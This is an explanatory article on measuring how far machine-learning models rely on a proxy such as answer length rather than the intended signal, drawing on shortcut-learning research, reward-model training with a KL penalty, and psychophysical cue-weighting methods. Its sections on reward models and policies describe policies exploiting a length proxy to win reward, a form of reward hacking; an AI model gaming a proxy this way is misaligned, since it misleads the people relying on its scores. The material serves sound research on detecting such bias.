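# Measuring how much a model relies on a proxy versus the intended signal

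## What does it mean for a model to rely on a proxy?

A machine-learning model relies on a proxy when its output depends on a property that usually accompanies what its designers want it to judge, but is distinct from it. Suppose designers train a program to give high scores to correct answers, and the correct answers in the training examples tend to be longer, perhaps because people who know a subject explain more. The program can then do well in training by using correctness, length, or any mixture of the two.

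Correctness is the *intended signal* here, the property of the input that the designers want the output to depend on. Length is the *proxy*, which papers also call a shortcut or a spurious feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "shortcut" and "spurious" as largely synonymous, though "spurious" often refers to an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to something a model easily learns to use. Correctness and length are both *cues*, meaning properties of the input that carry information about the right output. Perception researchers use "cue" more narrowly, for one of several noisy measurements of a single underlying stimulus, and *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) applies this usage to AI models. The designers choose which cue is the intended one, and nothing in the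 data marks it as such. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice as "in the eye of the beholder".

Answer length is one possible proxy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinical answers that won head-to-head comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, but often no better on the qualities that matter for safety. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied AI judges rating medical answers and found that, when the same judge rated answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Neither result proves that length itself caused the better outcomes, because longer answers may also have been better in ways that nobody recorded. The main difficulty in measuring reliance on length is telling these two explanations apart.

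### Why accuracy on ordinary data cannot separate two cues

Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A human annotator marks the better answer in each pair but makes some mistakes. One scorer always picks the correct answer, and another always picks the longer one. The counts below are invented.

| Number of pairs | The correct answer is | The annotator prefers | Correctness scorer | Length scorer |
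|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | longer | the correct answer | matches | matches |
| 10 | longer | the wrong answer | misses | misses |
| 10 | shorter | the correct answer | matches | misses |
| 10 | shorter | the wrong answer | misses | matches |
| **Total matches** | | | **80** | **80** |

Both scorers match the annotator 80 times out of 100. The two cues have the same *predictivity*, which is how often a cue alone gives the right label. More pairs from the same source would leave the scorers tied. They choose differently only in the 20 pairs where the correct answer is the shorter one. A test item like these, where two cues that usually agree point to different answers, is called a *cue conflict*.

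Length is a weaker cue in real preference data than in the table, but it still helps predict which response was preferred. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the rule "pick the longer response" matched the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on long-form answers to open questions, 59.6% on technical questions and 63.1% on dialogues. Models they trained on the same datasets reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%. On the open questions, a full language model therefore beat the length rule by about six points.

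Psychologists have met this problem in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues retell a case in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour vision disappeared. Wall colour was the intended signal and smell was the proxy. As long as each colour came with its own smell, ordinary trials could not have shown which one the rats were using, however many were run. The story is thinly documented. Its source is a personal communication from the researcher Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, rather than a published experiment. A similar anecdote is better documented. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces a tale that the physicist Richard Feynman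 told in 1974, about rats that found their way by cues such as the sound of the floor, to a University of Michigan research programme on "floor cues".

Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small neural network. They trained it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left corner and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures from the same source cannot show which rule a network has learned.

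Larger models behave the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT a hundred times on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although neither follows from the other, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies had the same design and training data, and their scores on the ordinary test did not reveal this variation.

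A model's overall accuracy also depends on how often the proxy and the intended signal conflict in the test. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined AI judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of items, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers removed items until that share reached 50%, the same judges scored barely above chance. For example, a judge that scores 66% on the original mix and 52% on the balanced one must be right about 91% of the time when the more informative answer is correct, and about 13% of the time when it is wrong.

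Ordinary accuracy can even rank models in the wrong order. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't change how the algorithms behave, and it shouldn't change the predictions either. A model that used every available feature explained 85% of the variation in the outcome on the original problems, but only 23% on the stretched ones. Another model, which used only features that stretching cannot alter, explained 45% on both.

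### Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

The answer-scoring program has a close counterpart in the training of chatbots. A *reward model* is a language model that developers have adapted to output one number for a prompt and a response, where a higher number should mean a better response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and adjust the reward model until its scores reproduce those labels. If the two responses get scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the reward model assigns to response 1 being preferred is

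$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the preferred response, averaged over all the pairs. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

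Suppose a simple reward model adds some points if an answer is the correct one of a pair and some points if it is the longer one. These two point values are *cue weights*. Each is the change in the score per unit change in one cue, with the other cue held fixed. When the correct answer is also the longer one, it outscores the other answer by the sum of the two weights. Training on such pairs can determine only that sum, which leaves the individual weights ambiguous.

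| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Probability for the correct answer when it is longer | Probability for the correct answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Real reward models are not sums of two terms, but their training labels also show only which response won, not why. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data. When two reward models built on different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time.

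What makes this more than a measurement puzzle is the next stage of training, in which developers optimize a second model against the reward model. That second model is the *policy*, the one that writes the responses. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. To stop the policy from drifting anywhere the score leads, developers subtract a *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The cost grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and the policy $\pi$ is trained to maximize

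$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that model, and a small one lets it chase reward.

The best policy under this objective is exactly the starting model's probability for each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution in its analysis. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point to the longer of two otherwise equal responses. The best policy then multiplies the starting odds of the longer response over the shorter one by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

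Singhal and colleagues tested how much a policy improves when it is trained on a proxy alone. They replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by length, giving the highest scores to those near a target length. On the open questions, the resulting policy won 56% of comparisons against its starting model, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged the comparisons and may favor longer responses, which weakens the result. Such a preference can't fully explain it, because on both datasets the length-trained policy also did better than taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model, even though those responses were longer. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policy's win rates dropped to 53% and 51%, and the researchers suspect that the penalty had been preventing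 repetitive padding.

### A question of degree

The scorers in the first table each used a single cue. Real models mostly use several, and often they should. A reward model can't establish with certainty whether a hard proof or an obscure fact is correct, and where its estimate is uncertain, the answer's length may carry some of the missing information. If the model could be certain, length would add no information about correctness. Hermann and colleagues show formally that when the intended signal and the proxy are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier relies partly on the proxy.

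A model's *reliance* on a cue is how much its output depends on that cue. Different measures of reliance can disagree about the same model, so a claim about reliance has to name its measure. Measuring reliance also requires testing the model itself, because a cue's predictivity describes only the data. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can favour the less predictive of two cues when it is easier to extract from the input. They call this ease of extraction *availability*.

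Measuring how much a model relies on length is therefore more informative than asking whether it uses length. If length predicted the label at all in training, a large enough test will nearly always find some effect. The model's reliance on length needs to be compared with its reliance on correctness and with a standard for how much it ought to rely on length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) requires that length make no difference to the reward once correctness is fixed, while Hermann and colleagues subtract the optimal classifier's reliance, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

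Cue conflicts alone do not show how much a model relies on a proxy. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of responses in which style conflicted with human preference. Four of the models gave the higher score to the response people preferred in only 20% to 36% of pairs, and the fifth did so in 51%. These percentages measure how often the preferred response won, but not by what margin. In the two-weight example, a reward model with weights of 1.1 on correctness and 0.9 on length would always score the short correct answer above the long wrong one, as would a model with weights of 2 and 0. But the margin would be 0.2 points for the first model and 2 points for the second, so a slightly longer wrong answer could reverse the first model's ranking.

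## How do psychologists measure the weight a person gives each cue?

Psychologists who study perception measure how much more weight a person gives one cue than another. They show the person an item whose cues disagree, then find the item whose cues agree that seems equal to it. From that match, they work out how much each cue influenced the judgement.

The standard example is an experiment that Marc Ernst and Martin Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2002. People judged the height of a small bar that they could see and feel at the same time. Both senses measured the height itself, so neither was a proxy in the way that answer length is.

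### Sight against touch

The bar was simulated and about 55 mm tall. Observers saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots reflected in a mirror. They gripped it between finger and thumb under the mirror, where they couldn't see their hand, while two motorized devices pushed back as a solid object would. The experimenters could therefore set the seen height and the felt height separately. Four people took part.

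The experimenters first measured the noise of each sense alone. Observers either saw or felt two bars in succession and chose the taller. One bar was always 55 mm tall and the other varied. A person with a noisy sense often gets close comparisons wrong, so the share of "taller" answers rises slowly as the varying bar grows. The threshold was the extra height at which observers called the varying bar taller 84% of the time. This threshold is $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise of a single estimate, because every trial compares two noisy estimates.

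The threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height (4.7 mm) for touch and about 4% (2.2 mm) for sight without added noise. The experimenters then added noise to the picture by displacing the dots at random in depth, and at the highest noise level the threshold for sight rose to 20% (11 mm).

These measurements predict how a person should combine the senses. If the errors of sight and touch are independent and follow a bell curve, the least noisy combination is a weighted average:

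$$\text{estimate} = w_V S_V + w_H S_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/s_V^2}{1/s_V^2 + 1/s_H^2}$$

Here $S_V$ and $S_H$ are the seen and felt heights (H is for "haptic"), $s_V$ and $s_H$ are the noise of each sense as a standard deviation, and $w_H$ is $1 - w_V$. If the noise is 2 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch, $w_V$ is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625)$, or 0.8. If the bar looks 53 mm tall and feels 57 mm tall, the estimate is $0.8 \times 53 + 0.2 \times 57$, or 53.8 mm. Halving a sense's noise quadruples its weight relative to the other's, because the formula uses the square of the noise. With the rounded thresholds from the experiment, the predicted weight for sight is about 0.82 when the picture is clean and 0.15 when it is noisiest.

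Next, the experimenters introduced a disagreement. They made the seen and felt heights of one bar differ by up to 6 mm, and asked observers to compare it with a second bar whose seen and felt heights agreed. They varied the height of the second bar until observers called it taller exactly half the time. That height is the *point of subjective equality*, or PSE. It reveals the person's combined estimate for the conflicting bar, and the weight follows from where it falls between the two heights:

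$$w_V = \frac{\text{PSE} - S_H}{S_V - S_H}$$

In the example, a PSE of 53.8 mm gives a weight of $(53.8 - 57)/(53 - 57)$, or 0.8. A PSE of 55 mm would give 0.5, which would mean the person relied on touch more than its noise justified.

The weights that Ernst and Banks measured were close to the predicted ones. Observers relied on sight when the picture was clean and mostly on touch when it was very noisy. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was presented. None of them noticed the conflicts between sight and touch. The result also explains an older finding called visual capture, in which people grasped a square while a distorting lens made it look like a rectangle, and they perceived a rectangle. Vision can dominate such judgements simply because its estimates are less noisy than those from touch.

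A person's PSE could shift because they average sight and touch, or because they go by sight on most trials and by touch on the rest. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring precision. An average of two noisy estimates is less noisy than either alone (1.8 mm in the example, against 2 mm for sight), while switching between senses makes judgements less consistent than relying on the better one. When people used sight and touch together, their thresholds matched the prediction for averaging.

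### Why experimenters keep the conflict small

The largest disagreement between cues in the height experiment was about 11% of the bar's height. Experimenters keep conflicts small because a sensible observer would not average cues that disagree widely. Landy, Maloney and Young, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, describe five cues that put an object about 2 metres away and a sixth that puts it at 20. The sixth is probably wrong, so the observer does better to ignore it. Its measured weight would then be close to zero, which would reveal little about how the person uses the same cue in ordinary scenes, where the cues roughly agree.

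Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, call the small-conflict method *perturbation analysis*. The experimenter moves one cue slightly away from the others and divides the change in the overall judgement by the size of the move:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\Delta\,\text{estimate}}{\Delta\,\text{cue}}$$

In the earliest of these experiments, one of the researchers was the observer and looked at what seemed to be the front half of a spotted tin can rocking back and forth. He could judge how far the can bulged towards him from the motion of the spots and from their texture, meaning how squashed they looked near the edges. The researchers kept the depth implied by motion at 6.6 cm and varied the depth implied by texture between 4.4 and 8.8 cm. For each combination, they found the PSE, the depth at which a can whose cues agreed looked equally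 deep. Plotted against the depth implied by texture, the PSEs lay on a straight line with a slope of 0.62, which is the weight on texture.

They then varied the shapes of the spots at random, which made texture a poorer guide to depth. The weight of texture fell to 0.41, and to 0.18 when they doubled the variation. Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion*, found the same kind of shift whether they corrupted texture or motion. In one condition of that later study, texture had a weight of 0.46, apparently for the same observer, judging by the initials on the graphs. A cue weight therefore applies to a person viewing a particular set of displays, and it can change when the displays change.

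The PSE formula for sight and touch also assumes that the two weights add up to one. Landy and colleagues describe degraded displays for which the separately measured weights on texture and motion added up to significantly less than one. They suspect that observers gave the remaining weight to cues that nobody had manipulated, such as the visible flatness of the screen. An experimenter who measured only the weight on texture and subtracted it from one would have overestimated the weight on motion.

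### When the cues disagree badly

Early evidence on large conflicts between cues was mixed. When the researchers widened the range of texture depths for the rocking can, the largest depths seemed to have less effect, but they did not find the data compelling. When only two cues conflict, an observer also has no majority to side with.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, explained why a cue's influence should fade. A flash and a sound from nearly the same place probably have a single cause, so a person gains by averaging their positions. If they come from far apart, they are more likely to be separate events, and averaging would only introduce error. The person can't be certain which is true, so the best estimate of the sound's position is a mixture:

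$$\hat{s} = p\,\hat{s}_{\text{one}} + (1-p)\,\hat{s}_{\text{two}}$$

Here $\hat{s}_{\text{one}}$ is the best estimate if there is one cause, a reliability-weighted average much like the one for sight and touch. The estimate for two causes, $\hat{s}_{\text{two}}$, ignores the flash. The probability $p$ of a single cause depends on how far apart the flash and the sound seem to be, how noisy each sense is, and how often the person expects sights and sounds to share a cause.

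The researchers analysed the responses of 19 people who saw a flash and heard a burst of noise, each at one of five positions spread over 20 degrees, and reported where each had come from. Fitting the model gave estimates of 2.1 degrees of sensory noise for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing, and a 28% initial expectation that the flash and the burst had a single cause. The model also includes a mild tendency to expect things straight ahead. The table applies the average fitted values to a sound that the person hears straight ahead, with a flash off to one side. The last row uses a larger separation than the experiment tested for a central sound.

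| Flash position | Probability of a single cause | Judged sound position if people always averaged | Judged sound position under causal inference | Apparent weight on the flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 36% | 4.6° | 1.6° | 0.33 |
| 10° | 27% | 9.2° | 2.5° | 0.25 |
| 20° | 7% | 18.4° | 1.3° | 0.07 |

The person's senses and expectations are identical in all three rows, yet the apparent weight falls from 0.33 to 0.07. Körding and colleagues conclude that linear weights alone cannot fully describe such an observer. Their model explained 97% of the variance in the pooled responses, compared with 56% for the traditional model, which assumes people always average the cues. The later review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026) likewise describes a gradual change from combining cues to separating them, with partial combination at intermediate distances. *Crossmodal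 interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* (2026) recounts how researchers have since applied the same model to other illusions, including the rubber-hand and size-weight illusions.

Measuring cue weights only on selected trials can give misleading results. In an experiment that Körding and colleagues reanalysed, people pointed to a sound and also reported whether it shared a cause with a flash. When they reported separate causes, they placed the sound farther from the flash than it really was. Random error explains this apparent negative weight on the flash. People tended to report separate causes when random error had already made the sound seem far from the flash, so sorting trials by that report selected the errors that pointed away from it.

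### Weights from many random trials

The PSE method takes hundreds of comparisons to produce one or two weights. When there are more cues, researchers often vary them all at random, record the judgement on each trial, and use regression to estimate how much each cue contributed. Landy and colleagues mention a method of this kind that Berg proposed in 1989 for listening tasks.

Speech is a natural example, because a listener can tell most pairs of speech sounds apart in several ways. English "b" and "p" differ in voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vibration in the vocal cords. They also differ in the pitch at which the following vowel begins. An experimenter can synthesize syllables with random combinations of the two and ask a listener to label each one. If $P$ is the probability of answering "p", a logistic regression fits

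$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is voice onset time and $x_2$ is pitch. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the answer, a scale on which shifts don't flatten out when $P$ is near 0 or 1. The coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the cue weights. Milliseconds and hertz aren't comparable, so researchers usually divide each cue by its standard deviation first.

Suppose $b_0$ is 0, $b_1$ is 3 and $b_2$ is 1. If a syllable's voice onset time is one standard deviation towards "b", its pitch must be three standard deviations towards "p" for the listener to be evenly split. That balance point is a PSE, so the regression and the matching method measure the same trade-off. The coefficients also depend on the listener's consistency, so someone who weighs the cues in the same ratio but guesses more often will have a smaller $b_1$ and $b_2$.

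The cues have to vary independently in the test items. If every syllable with a long voice onset time also has a high pitch, regression can recover only their combined effect, just as training pairs can't separate correctness from length if the correct answer is always longer. But when cues vary randomly, some trials will contain large conflicts between them by chance, and the person may weigh the cues differently on those trials. A single set of coefficients would average over these differences.

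In 2006, Lori Holt and Andrew Lotto trained listeners to sort artificial sounds that differed in centre frequency and modulation frequency. They matched the two features for how easily people could hear differences in them and how well they predicted the correct category. Listeners still relied more on centre frequency, even after Holt and Lotto made it less informative. The preference reversed only when they made centre frequency more variable. How well a feature predicted the category did not by itself determine its weight, and Hermann and colleagues found the same for neural networks.

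Experience with a language also affects how much weight listeners give a cue. Llanos, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2013), in *Auditory Enhancement and Second Language Experience in Spanish and English Weighting*, studied how listeners use the vowel's starting pitch to tell such consonants apart. Spanish speakers learning English gave it significantly more weight than the other two groups of listeners did. The researchers suggest that when the main cue places two foreign sounds in the same native category, learners may rely too heavily on a secondary cue.

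Judging whether a listener relies too heavily on a cue requires a standard, and the noise formula for sight and touch does not apply directly to speech. Toscano and McMurray (2010) point out that a speech cue's reliability depends on how much the cue varies within each category and how far apart the categories are. A listener may hear voice onset time precisely and still find it a poor guide if the values for "b" and "p" overlap.

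### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik built this comparison between a cue's influence and its real value into his *lens model*. A judge can't observe the quality of interest directly and has to infer it from visible cues. Diagrams of the model show the cues as a lens between the true quality and the judgement. Using the same cases, a researcher regresses the true quality on the cues to find how valid each cue is, and regresses the judgements on the cues to find how much weight the judge gives each one.

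A teacher might grade essays without knowing which students understand the subject. If, with the other cues held fixed, one standard deviation of extra length goes with 0.1 standard deviations more understanding but grades 0.4 standard deviations higher, the teacher is giving length four times the weight that its link to understanding justifies. The PSE method would measure the teacher's weight on length, but not the 0.1 to compare it with.

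A standard formula separates the reasons why a judge can be wrong. When the parts of the quality and the judgement that the regressions miss are unrelated to each other, the judge's accuracy is

$$r_a = G \, R_e \, R_s$$

where $r_a$ is the correlation between the judgements and the truth, $R_e$ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_s$ measures how well they predict the judgements. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and reaches 1 when the judge weighs the cues in the right proportions. With $G = 0.95$, $R_e = 0.8$ and $R_s = 0.6$, accuracy is about 0.46. This judge has nearly the right weights but applies them inconsistently.

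Psychologists call the judge's half of the analysis *policy capturing*. They often compare the captured weights with the weights judges say they use. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarize earlier research as showing that judges have real but partial insight into their own weights. They add that a low match can mean that judges lack insight, judge inconsistently, or had different cues in mind from the ones the researcher measured.

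In their own study, 1,396 people stated how much they valued seven qualities in chatbot responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who valued a quality highly tended to favour chatbots that other participants perceived as strong in it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to match it. Features the survey had not asked about, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as those text measures. What people wrote about length corresponded more closely to their ratings, as those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

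Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt from the same person, which rules out differences between prompts or raters. But nobody had edited the responses to differ only in length, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. The study also had a median of six conversations per person, so it estimated individual weights poorly.

### Are people close to optimal?

Many perception researchers have concluded that people weigh cues about as well as the noise in their senses allows. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) report that earlier studies of sight and touch found nearly optimal combination when the seen and felt objects were in the same place. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, go further and state that people optimally solve the problem of whether signals come from one cause or two.

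Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison challenged this view in a 2018 review, *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*. They described eight classes of suboptimal judgement, including giving cues the wrong weights. They urged researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build models that explain it across many tasks. The journal published replies, and Rahnev and Denison titled their answer *Behavior is sensible but not globally optimal*.

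The dispute is partly about how demanding each test is. In the height experiment, the noise in each sense, measured separately, determined the predicted weights, so the prediction could easily have failed. The test of precision was weaker. With a clean picture, the rounded thresholds predict about 2.0 mm for sight and touch together, compared with 2.2 mm for sight alone, and data from four observers can hardly confirm or rule out such a small difference. The predicted gain is largest when the two senses are equally noisy, and even then the threshold falls by only 29%.

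The causal-inference model is more flexible, because the researchers fitted people's expectations to the same responses they were using the model to explain. A good fit shows that people behaved optimally given those expectations, but the expectations could be wrong. The fitted expectation of a single cause was 28%, whereas the flash and the sound shared a position on only 20% of the trials that had both. Körding and colleagues see no reason why the nervous system should be optimal in all circumstances, and expect it to be close to optimal mainly on problems that matter in everyday life.

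Researchers are still looking for tests that do not depend on people's reports. Scarfe, Horwood and Riddell (2026), in *Testing models of sensory cue integration with physiological measurements*, inferred cue weights from how the eyes turn and refocus as a target changes distance. The eyes' responses to single cues predicted their response to combined cues well, and this was clearer for turning than for refocusing.

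Psychologists can measure a person's cue weights without knowing whether they are optimal, because the PSE and the regression coefficients only describe what the person does. Landy and colleagues recommend using the optimal rule as a null hypothesis, so that departures from it show where human perception makes compromises.

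## How much weight does a partly reliable proxy deserve?

The teacher in the lens-model example gave length a weight of 0.4, when its link to understanding justified only 0.1. Suppose a program takes over the grading and gives length a weight of 0.2. That is half the teacher's weight but still twice what the link to understanding justifies, and if length should have no effect, it is too high by the full 0.2.

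Researchers use all three of these standards. Hermann and colleagues compare a model with the statistically best classifier for its training data, much as perception researchers compare people with an ideal observer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, 2021) require that a model's output not change when only the proxy changes, and Fein and colleagues apply the same requirement to length in reward models. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (*Feature blindness*, 2022) compare networks with people who learned the same task. Developers who train a reward model on human preferences also adopt human weights in effect, because a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would reproduce any preference the annotators had for length.

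The statistically best weight depends on which label the model is trained to predict. If the grading program learns from the teacher's grades, the weight that best fits its training data is 0.4, the same as the human weight. The best weight would be 0.1 only if the program learned from a true record of each student's understanding. Comparing a model with the best classifier for its labels therefore can't reveal a fault in the labels themselves.

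### The best weight for two noisy cues

Hermann and colleagues set up an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, which could stand for correct and wrong answers. The intended cue $z_c$ ("core") and the proxy $z_s$ ("shortcut") are numbers that average $+\mu$ in class +1 and $-\mu$ in class −1, with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 1. Guessing the class from the sign of one cue is right with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, the share of a standard bell curve below $\mu$. An intended cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu_c = 1.28$, and a proxy that is right 85% of the time has $\mu_s = 1.04$.

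The noise in the two cues may be correlated. A fluent writer's answers might look more correct than they are and also run longer than usual, for example. If the correlation is $\sigma$, the best classifier adds up the cues with weights proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the class means:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_c \\ w_s \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} \mu_c \\ \mu_s \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} \mu_c - \sigma\mu_s \\ \mu_s - \sigma\mu_c \end{pmatrix}$$

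With independent noise, the weights are 1.28 and 1.04, so the proxy should get about 45% of the total weight (1.04/2.32). With a correlation of 0.6, the weights are $1.28 - 0.6 \times 1.04 = 0.66$ and $1.04 - 0.6 \times 1.28 = 0.27$, and the proxy's share falls to about 29%.

| Proxy is right | Noise correlation | Proxy's share of the weight | Accuracy with the intended cue alone | Accuracy with both cues |
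|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 45% | 90% | 95.0% |
| 85% | 0.6 | 29% | 90% | 90.7% |
| 78% | 0.6 | 0% | 90% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 0.6 | negative | 90% | 90.6% |

At that correlation, the proxy's weight reaches zero when $\mu_s$ is $0.6 \times 1.28$, or 0.77, which means the proxy is right 78% of the time. Such a proxy still predicts the label, but it adds no information beyond the intended cue. A weaker proxy should get a negative weight. If it is right 70% of the time, the best classifier gives it a weight of −0.25 for every 1 on the intended cue. A high reading on such a weak proxy mostly reflects the noise it shares with the intended cue, so subtracting a fraction of that reading from the intended cue makes the cue more accurate.

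Hermann and colleagues point out that even an optimal classifier relies partly on a correlated proxy. The correlation they mean is $\sigma$, the correlation between the noise in the two cues. This is easy to misread, because two cues that both follow the label will be correlated across the whole dataset whether or not their noise is. By their formula, the proxy deserves weight even when the noise is independent, and in these examples correlated noise reduces that weight.

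### The price of ignoring a proxy

Veitch and colleagues call their standard *counterfactual invariance*. Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if the proxy had taken the value $z$. A model $f$ is invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$. Their example of a violation is a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and changes its output when someone changes the gender of the sentence's subject. The idea is closely related to counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision about a person to be the same as if that person had belonged to another group.

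A length-invariant scorer's scores can still correlate with length. If longer answers are more often correct, they will get higher scores on average. Invariance only means that the score stays the same when someone changes an answer's length without changing its correctness.

In the artificial task, an invariant classifier gives the proxy no weight and is right 90% of the time. When the proxy alone is right 85% of the time, ignoring it lowers accuracy by five percentage points if the noise is independent, but by less than one point if the noise correlation is 0.6. Ignoring the proxy helps when its link to the label breaks, because the weights that were best for the training data are no longer best. If the proxy stops predicting the label, the accuracy of a classifier with the best weights for independent noise drops from 95% to 84%, and if the link reverses, it drops to 63%. The invariant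 classifier stays at 90% in both cases.

Invariance can be too strict even for someone who expects the data to change. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance can require a model to discard information that is useful in every setting where the model might operate. For example, an invariant grader couldn't use essay length even if longer essays showed slightly more understanding in every school.

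### Measuring the excess

To find out how far a trained network departs from the best classifier, Hermann and colleagues test both on 900 probe points. These form a grid of 30 values of the intended cue by 30 values of the proxy, with each cue running from $-3\mu$ to $+3\mu$. The cues point to different classes in half of the grid, so it contains many more conflicts than the training data. The score is

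$$\text{reliance} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\hat{y}\,(\operatorname{sign} z_s - \operatorname{sign} z_c)\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's decision at a probe point and the average runs over the grid. The bracket is zero wherever the cues agree, so only the conflicts affect the score. If the decisions take the values +1 and −1, like the class labels, the score equals the share of conflicts in which the model sides with the proxy minus the share in which it sides with the intended cue. It runs from −1 for a model that uses only the intended cue to +1 for one that uses only the proxy.

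*Shortcut bias* is the model's reliance minus the best classifier's reliance. For the 85% proxy with a noise correlation of 0.6, the best classifier follows the proxy in about 16% of the conflicts on the grid, which gives it a reliance of about −0.67. A network that followed each cue equally often would have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of about 0.67.

The paper does not state how it codes the decisions. Coding them as +1 and −1 gives the theoretical range it reports, but it also says that scores lie between 0 and 1 in practice, which conflicts with the best classifier scoring below zero. The scores are therefore safer to use for comparing networks than as exact measures of reliance.

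### Networks and easy cues

The networks in these experiments take a list of 100 numbers as input, and the researchers spread each cue, $z_c$ and $z_s$, across that list in its own random pattern. Multiplying the proxy's pattern by a large factor makes the proxy more available but no more predictive, because its sign is right exactly as often as before.

Hermann and colleagues trained eight-layer networks, keeping the intended cue right 90% of the time and the noise correlation at 0.6. When the proxy was also right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the proxy if it was the more available cue. When the proxy was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the intended cue. The paper plots the decisions of one network with a shortcut bias of 0.53.

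Deeper networks also had a larger bias when an 85% proxy was amplified 64 times as much as the intended cue. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, stayed fairly close to the best classifier, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias. The researchers could also produce a bias without amplification by passing the intended cue through several layers of a random network, which made it harder to recover.

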